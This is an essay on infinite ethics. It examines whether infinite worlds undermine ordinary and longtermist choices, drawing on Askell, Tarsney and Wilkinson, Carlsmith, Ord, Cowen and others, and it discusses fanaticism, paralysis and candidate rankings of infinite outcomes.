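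Unlike Boltzmann brains, these populations would exist only if somebody survived to create them. So if you make human extinction less likely this century, you also very slightly raise the probability that infinitely many people will exist. If you influence which values and institutions last, you may change the probability that a civilisation able to create these populations would do so, and what lives it would create. What you eat for breakfast probably changes none of these probabilities, so you can choose it as though the world were finite.

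This is awkward for Askell, because few people worry that infinite ethics will undermine their everyday choices. The priorities she was discussing were reducing existential risk and working on AI policy, which people choose largely for the difference they could make to humanity's long-run future. Tarsney and Wilkinson acknowledge that the most difficult problems may arise "in precisely those cases to which the longtermist thesis is supposed to apply". We may still be able to rank the options in those cases, but not by ignoring the infinite part of the world.

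It is also unclear how many everyday choices this defence covers. It holds for choices that make no difference to humanity's chances of survival, but even buying bed nets might make a difference. Bed nets save children's lives, which could slightly affect a country's population, economy and politics. If our evidence gives us any reason to think that this changes humanity's chances of survival, even by one part in a quadrillion, then buying bed nets has infinite predictable effects too.

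### Choices as evidence

So far we have assumed that an action matters only through what it causes. In a footnote, Tarsney and Wilkinson consider dropping that assumption. On evidential decision theory, you should choose the action that would give you the best evidence that things go well, whether or not it causes them to. If space is infinite, it probably contains infinitely many people almost exactly like you, facing almost exactly the same choice. They are too far away for you to influence, but if you give money to charity, that is strong evidence that they do too, so your choice changes the prospects of infinitely many people.

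In *On infinite ethics*, Joe Carlsmith (2022) contrasts this with causing infinite effects, which would probably need new science, such as a way to make new universes. The evidential route needs only an infinite universe, which mainstream cosmology allows, and an unusual decision theory. If we should treat doubts about decision theories like doubts about facts, as some philosophers hold, even a slight credence in a non-causal theory would slightly change the prospects of infinitely many people.

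This threatens ordinary choices that seemed safe. Suppose a donation lowers the donor's welfare by 1 unit and raises the recipient's by 10. If we consider only what you cause, the differences add up to 9, so you should give. If infinitely many people like you do the same, there are infinitely many losses of 1 and gains of 10. If we count one donor for each recipient, the sum grows forever. If we count eleven donors for each recipient, every group comes to −11 + 10 = −1, and the sum falls forever. Sum of Differences therefore doesn't imply that it is better if everyone gives. Someone who adds up value over regions of space could still approve of the giving, provided that donors and recipients are spread evenly enough for every large region to gain, but Askell rejects rankings that depend on where people are.

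A committed causal decision theorist can reject the whole line of thought, but anyone less certain of that theory has to explain why a small credence in the alternative shouldn't count.

### Is everything within reach finite?

In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue for the stronger conclusion that no decision can involve infinite value unless our current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so most galaxies are moving out of reach. They put the edge of the reachable region at about 14.5 billion light-years, compared with 46.5 billion for the part we can observe. Time is also limited, because current theories predict that ordinary matter will eventually decay and black holes will evaporate, leaving isolated particles that can't support life or computation. And a finite region can store only a finite amount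 of information, at most about 8 × 10¹²¹ bits for everything we can reach. This means there are finitely many possible arrangements of matter, so the best can be only finitely better than the worst.

They apply the same reasoning to people who call some things infinitely valuable. Suppose you would never trade a human life for any number of bananas. By their estimate, the Milky Way has enough mass for about 2 × 10⁴³ bananas. If you value a life at one banana more than that, you will make the same choices as someone who values it at infinitely many.

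Sandberg and Manheim agree that Boltzmann brains don't matter to our decisions, because we can't predict how we affect them. They make one exception, for setting off a vacuum collapse that destroys space as we know it, if anyone could do that. This would foreseeably prevent all later Boltzmann brains from forming, and whether that was good or bad would depend on what their experiences would have been like.

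The argument's weak point is that the physics could be wrong. Sandberg and Manheim reply that new theories have tended to impose limits, as relativity did with the speed of light, and that several independent findings would have to be mistaken for life to go on for ever. These are good reasons to think infinite value unlikely, but they don't make its probability zero, and Sandberg and Manheim concede that any chance of error brings back an infinite expected value. In a discussion of *The Upper Limit of Value* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader put the chance that we misunderstand the finitude of physics above 0.1%, which is much too high to dismiss.

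Sandberg and Manheim do suggest disregarding probabilities so small that no possible observation could convince us the event had happened. A chance of one in a thousand is far above that threshold. They also question whether we should maximise expected value here. A gambler who repeatedly takes good bets can expect her luck to even out, but we get only one set of physical laws. This may be a reason for caution about staking everything on infinite value, but it is no longer an argument that all the value within our reach is finite.

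### Cowen's ice cream

The economist Tyler Cowen (2018) read Askell's thesis after hearing the podcast and responded in a blog post with the same title, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*. If you give him some chocolate ice cream, he seems to be better off, and he thinks we should be able to judge this without giving undue attention to the rest of the cosmos. But he is unsure, because an infinite universe contains an infinite amount of ice cream both before and after the gift, which makes it hard to see what the gift adds. He even wonders whether one ice cream might "push out" another.

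Sum of Differences removes that doubt. If Cowen gains 1 and everyone else is exactly as well off as before, the world is better by 1, however much ice cream there is elsewhere. But this assumes the gift doesn't also affect infinitely many people, so it raises the same questions about physics and decision theory.

In his main argument, Cowen readily accepts that infinite worlds are incomparable, and calls this "the friend of comparability in the world we live in". The universe may be infinite or finite, and if all our options are incomparable in the infinite case, that case gives us no reason to prefer any of them. We can then decide by what would be best if the universe is finite. Bostrom had earlier considered much the same argument, using a choice between feeding the starving and committing genocide. On this argument, if nothing we do can matter in an infinite world, we should feed the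 starving because that is better in a finite one.

This works only if no option is ever better than another in the infinite case, but sometimes one is. As Askell showed with actions P, Q and R, ignoring the infinite world only when the options are incomparable can lead to a circle. Cowen could escape the circle by always ignoring the infinite case, but incomparability doesn't justify that, because the options are sometimes comparable. If our descendants might one day create infinitely many happy people and no unhappy ones, making their survival more likely is plainly better in the infinite case.

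## Actions that might affect infinitely many people

Tarsney and Wilkinson give an example of a choice with infinite predictable effects. There is a 50% chance that an infinite population will one day exist, in which everyone would have a welfare of 1, and we can raise that chance to 51%. Ordinary expected values don't distinguish the two options, because 50% of infinity and 51% of infinity are both infinite. But we can instead add up the differences for each possible person. Each becomes one percentage point more likely to have a welfare of 1, which adds 0.01 to their expected welfare. With infinitely many such people, the sum grows without limit whatever order we add in, so it is better to raise the chance.

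Raising the chance is also better than any finite benefit. Suppose that leaving the chance at 50% would let you give a welfare of 1 to a billion people who would otherwise have 0. That subtracts a billion from the sum, which still grows without limit. The same is true even if you could raise the chance by only a trillionth of a percentage point.

This is fanaticism, and Tarsney and Wilkinson think that anyone who extends the total view to infinite worlds should accept it. Joe Carlsmith's essay on infinite ethics shows how hard that is to accept. In his example, you live in a finite world where everyone is miserable, and you can press one of two buttons. The blue button is certain to create a vast utopia that lasts for trillions of years. The red button has an extremely small chance of creating a utopia that lasts forever, and the fanatic presses it. She would still press it if it also tortured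 a huge number of kittens, or if the prize were a single, slightly happy lizard floating in space for eternity. People who are fanatical about very large finite numbers can at least try to argue that no real choice offers them such a bet, but that argument isn't available to someone who gives any credence to an infinite payoff.

Tarsney and Wilkinson think that such infinite stakes strengthen the case for longtermism. An infinite population that we could create or improve would almost certainly live in the far future, because it would require endless time, technology that doesn't exist yet, or both. So a longtermist who gave reducing extinction risk somewhat higher priority than fighting poverty would now have to give it absolute priority over fighting poverty.

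But a fanatic has no reason to consider only extinction. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention in a footnote that heaven and hell are also possible sources of infinite value, and may not lie in the far future. If missionary work had a slightly better chance of producing infinite happiness than work on pandemics, the fanatic would have to become a missionary. Carlsmith says he would feel nervous if someone converted to Catholicism because it seemed slightly more likely than other religions, or left a job in biological risk to help humanity break out of a computer simulation. Fanaticism supports the priorities Askell discussed only if they offer the best chance of infinite value, and it's hard to see how anyone could be confident that they do.

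### When the infinite population is mixed

The first example is easy because everyone in the infinite population is happy. Suppose instead that the population would contain infinitely many people at welfare level 1 and infinitely many at −1, and that you can again raise the chance that it exists from 50% to 51%. Each possible person now contributes either 0.01 or −0.01 to the sum, with infinitely many of each, so the total again depends on the order in which we count them. Tarsney and Wilkinson see no intuitively clear answer and think the two options may well be incomparable.

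This is closer to the real choice about extinction, since a very large future would probably contain some lives that are not worth living. The answer may also depend on what we count as value locations. Suppose the humans in that future would have good lives and the animals bad ones. If the locations are individuals, and no human could have been an animal, then infinitely many locations do well and infinitely many do badly. If the locations are places and times, any of them could hold a human or an animal. Our action might then change the prospects of each in much the same way, which would make the options easier to compare.

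In another of their cases, a future society will have an infinite population whatever we do, but we can affect how much it cares about inequality.

| Society | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Everyone after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less equal | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 and 6 in turn |
| More equal | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 in turn |
| Difference | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 and 2 in turn |

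The two societies are equally likely at first, and you can raise the chance of the less equal one to 51%. If we take the people in the order shown, each pair adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the sum of the differences, so the less equal society looks better. But there are infinitely many people of each kind, so we could instead group three who lose with each one who gains. Each group adds −3 + 2 = −1, so the more equal society looks better.

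### Paralysed or fanatical

Wiblin told Askell in the 80,000 Hours interview that he had expected infinite ethics to make people fanatical, but that it seemed to leave us "more paralyzed than fanatical". She agreed. Fanaticism does worry her, but without a ranking of infinite outcomes, a fanatic couldn't tell which one to pursue. She thinks we need some ranking before we can ask whether it is plausible.

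That is true of the mixed population, but not of the happy one. Even without a complete ranking, fanaticism can arise if we can compare a single pair of infinite outcomes and have some chance of affecting which one happens. So we could be fanatical in some choices and paralysed in others. Askell's principle of No Infinite Risks leads to both, since it is fanatical and helped produce the circle in the patients case.

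In his paper on infinite ethics, Nick Bostrom wrote that paralysis "should count as a reductio by everyone's standards", meaning that it refutes any theory that implies it. Every moral theory has some odd implications, which its other merits may excuse, but he does not think anything could excuse this one. Most people in the field agree. Tarsney and Wilkinson know of one exception, the philosopher Quentin Smith, who argued in 2003 that if the future is infinite, then in practice nothing we do matters.

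Bostrom also objects to escaping paralysis by disregarding the possibility of an infinite world. Someone who did this consistently would refuse to fund a scientific project that could succeed only if the universe is infinite, and would have to keep insisting that the universe is finite, however strong the evidence against it became. This is a good reason not to believe the world is finite just because that would be convenient for ethics. It is less clearly a reason against ignoring infinite worlds in moral decisions while believing whatever the evidence supports, though Askell's case of Bob, described earlier, counts against that too.

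Carlsmith adds a problem for people who accept incomparability and say that we may then choose either option. His example starts with a world that has one person at every whole-number level of welfare. He would pay a dollar to raise everyone in it by 1. A third world has the same pattern of welfare but entirely different people, so it is incomparable with both the original and the improved world. He may therefore swap the improved world for the third, and then the third for the original, which leaves him where he started but a dollar poorer. These trades are hypothetical, but they show that "choose either" can't be a complete rule for someone who faces a series of choices.

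### What newer rankings give up

If we can neither accept paralysis nor ignore infinity, we need a better ranking, but Goodman and Lederman prove a limit on how much better it can be. Their result for worlds with only two welfare levels extends to worlds with any finite number of levels if we add the axiom that when one world is at least as good as another, it remains so after we average both, person by person, with the same third world. Sum of Differences, which looked like a cautious starting point in the previous section, then gives the most complete ranking that satisfies Pareto, impartiality under every reshuffling and this new axiom. The two societies in the table therefore stay incomparable under these axioms.

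The extra axiom is disputable, since it rules out some views on which equality matters for its own sake, and the theorem fails for worlds with infinitely many different welfare levels. The practical effect is small in any case, because choices with finite effects keep their usual ranking and most choices that shape an infinite future remain unranked. If later philosophers do rank those futures, they will probably do it by rejecting an axiom.

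Ord keeps Pareto and the rule that reordering finitely many people or times changes nothing, but he lets infinite reorderings matter. If ω is the value of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, then on his method the less equal society in the table is better, because it is worth about 4ω and the more equal one about 3.5ω. He can also say that a universe where 99% of the people on every planet are happy is better than one where 99% are miserable, which seems obviously right.

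The ranking depends on the order in which we list people, so that order has to be meaningful. Suppose we list the same people so that three badly off people come before each well-off one. The first society then averages (2 + 2 + 2 + 6)/4 = 3 and the second (3 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 3.25, and the ranking reverses. Ord says he can't see how to apply his method to people who have no order, so he adds up value over space, working outwards from a central point. He grants that physics gives us no reason to pick one point as the centre. Some of his sums also depend on an arbitrary choice in how we construct the infinite numbers. He can avoid that arbitrariness by leaving those cases unranked. Other mathematicians have proved that any ranking that satisfies Pareto and ignores finite reorderings must either leave some cases unranked or be one that nobody can fully write down.

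Ord's method is fanatical, as he admits, so it still puts infinite benefits before finite ones. But it distinguishes between infinite benefits. A 51% chance of ω is worth 0.51ω, and an endless utopia is worth far more than a lizard's endless life. He suggests addressing fanaticism by limiting what morality can demand of us, so that pursuing an infinite benefit might be better but not required. His clearest practical advice is for economists. Many of them give less weight to future welfare partly because this keeps infinite totals finite, and he thinks "it would be rash to change our fundamental values about finite situations" for that reason. People who already care about future generations don't need to change their priorities.

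In a February 2026 conversation with Wiblin, Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, described a different approach, which he intends to address fanaticism and infinite ethics, among other problems. On his "saturation view", variety is valuable in itself, and further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. If the value of each kind of life levels off and there are finitely many kinds, even an infinite population has only finite value. Raising the chance of such a population from 50% to 51% would then no longer outweigh everything else.

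But an infinite universe is a problem for the saturation view, because every kind of life may already exist infinitely many times in places we can never reach. If those lives count as copies, nothing we do here adds anything, and we face paralysis again. If they don't count, its defenders need to explain why distance matters. In practice, the view would mostly affect what sort of future to aim for. MacAskill wants a rich variety of lives rather than a universe filled with copies of the single best one.

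Infinite ethics could change priorities much more if it led people to stop adding up everyone's welfare. Tarsney and Wilkinson list four alternatives, which are to discount the future, care mainly about those close to us, count only people who will exist whatever we choose, or ignore very small probabilities. All four weaken the case for longtermism, so someone who adopted one because of these puzzles might reasonably move from extinction risks to present poverty. Tarsney and Wilkinson think each alternative has worse problems than the existing ways of ranking infinite outcomes. They admit that others will disagree, and that the difficulties of infinite ethics count somewhat in favour of moral views that give less support to longtermism.

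### Leaving the problem to wiser people

Carlsmith doesn't expect a satisfactory ranking soon, and thinks one may have to wait for great advances in mathematics, physics and decision theory. His favourite is probably expansionism, which compares the value inside larger and larger regions of space and time. But it implies that if there were an endless line of happy planets, pulling them all an inch closer together would be worth adding any finite number of terrible ones.

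In *#152* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), Carlsmith mainly criticises what he calls the utilitarian dream, the hope that we can adopt one simple theory, maximise expected happiness and accept whatever follows. When he once began to offer a utilitarian friend a counterexample, the friend interrupted: "Joe, I bite all the bullets." Carlsmith argues that in an infinite world this friend wouldn't know which bullets to bite, because there is no longer a well-defined total to maximise. The friend would have to patch his theory, which he used to mock other people for doing.

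Other theories have the problem too. Carlsmith says even virtue ethicists need to be able to choose between an infinite heaven and an infinite hell. Askell made the same point to Wiblin about people who think some duties hold whatever the consequences. They can say we should do our duty even if it harms infinitely many people, but she thinks this is a terrible result and compares it to Kant's refusal to allow a lie to a murderer.

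Carlsmith also thinks that our actions may already have infinite stakes. His best guess is that some non-causal decision theory is correct, and he understands that an infinite universe is at least plausible. So he gives a substantial probability to everything he does being evidence about what infinitely many others do. He doubts that we can respond by simply improving our own surroundings, as we would anyway, and trusting our counterparts to do the same, because our choices may also be linked to those of beings very unlike us.

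Even so, he doesn't want people to act on any of this now. He wants us to help humanity reach a wise and technologically mature future and "let our successors take it from there". In the interview he calls this wisdom longtermism, which aims for a civilisation that can understand what matters and act on it, including things we haven't thought of. Welfare longtermism, by contrast, is about the welfare of the finitely many people who might live in the part of the universe we can reach.

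### How far Askell and Carlsmith agree

Their advice for today is almost the same, since neither wants people to leave their present work for infinite ethics and both want to keep the question open for later. MacAskill similarly hopes society will reach a state from which it can steer itself towards a good future, without deciding now what that future should be.

But their reasons for waiting differ. Askell thinks the problem isn't urgent, so for her, keeping later research possible is only a small extra consideration. Carlsmith thinks we would handle infinite stakes badly, so for him, the main thing to do is reach a future with researchers who could handle them better. He can imagine people in the future being horrified at how casually we treated those stakes. If he is right, Askell's advice to wait would be good but her reason for it would be wrong, because the puzzles might be extremely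 urgent for anyone competent to deal with them.

Carlsmith also gives a way to check whether the problem can wait, whereas Askell mostly assumed that it can. He thinks a few people should look for anything in these puzzles that matters now and that we can't leave to future people. When he hears an argument for acting immediately, he asks whether it identifies something better than letting future people deal with the problem, and he doesn't think it is enough to argue that infinities might matter somehow.

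He acknowledges that waiting could go wrong. A civilisation might survive without becoming wise, or become wise and discover that we should have done something else while we had the chance. His advice, like Askell's, relies on a ranking that infinite ethics puts in doubt. He replies that our theories are only tools: "Philosophy has broken, but life has not broken." He would blame any theory that implies it doesn't matter whether you stab a pencil into your eye, or whether there is a nuclear war.

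This is much like the reply Askell could give in the patients case, and it has the same weakness: few of us are as sure that a long future will be good on the whole as we are about the pencil. When Wiblin and colleagues pressed him on this, he said that a rigorous argument would need probabilities for the different possible futures and some idea of how good each would be. If those futures are infinite and mixed, nobody yet knows how to compare them.
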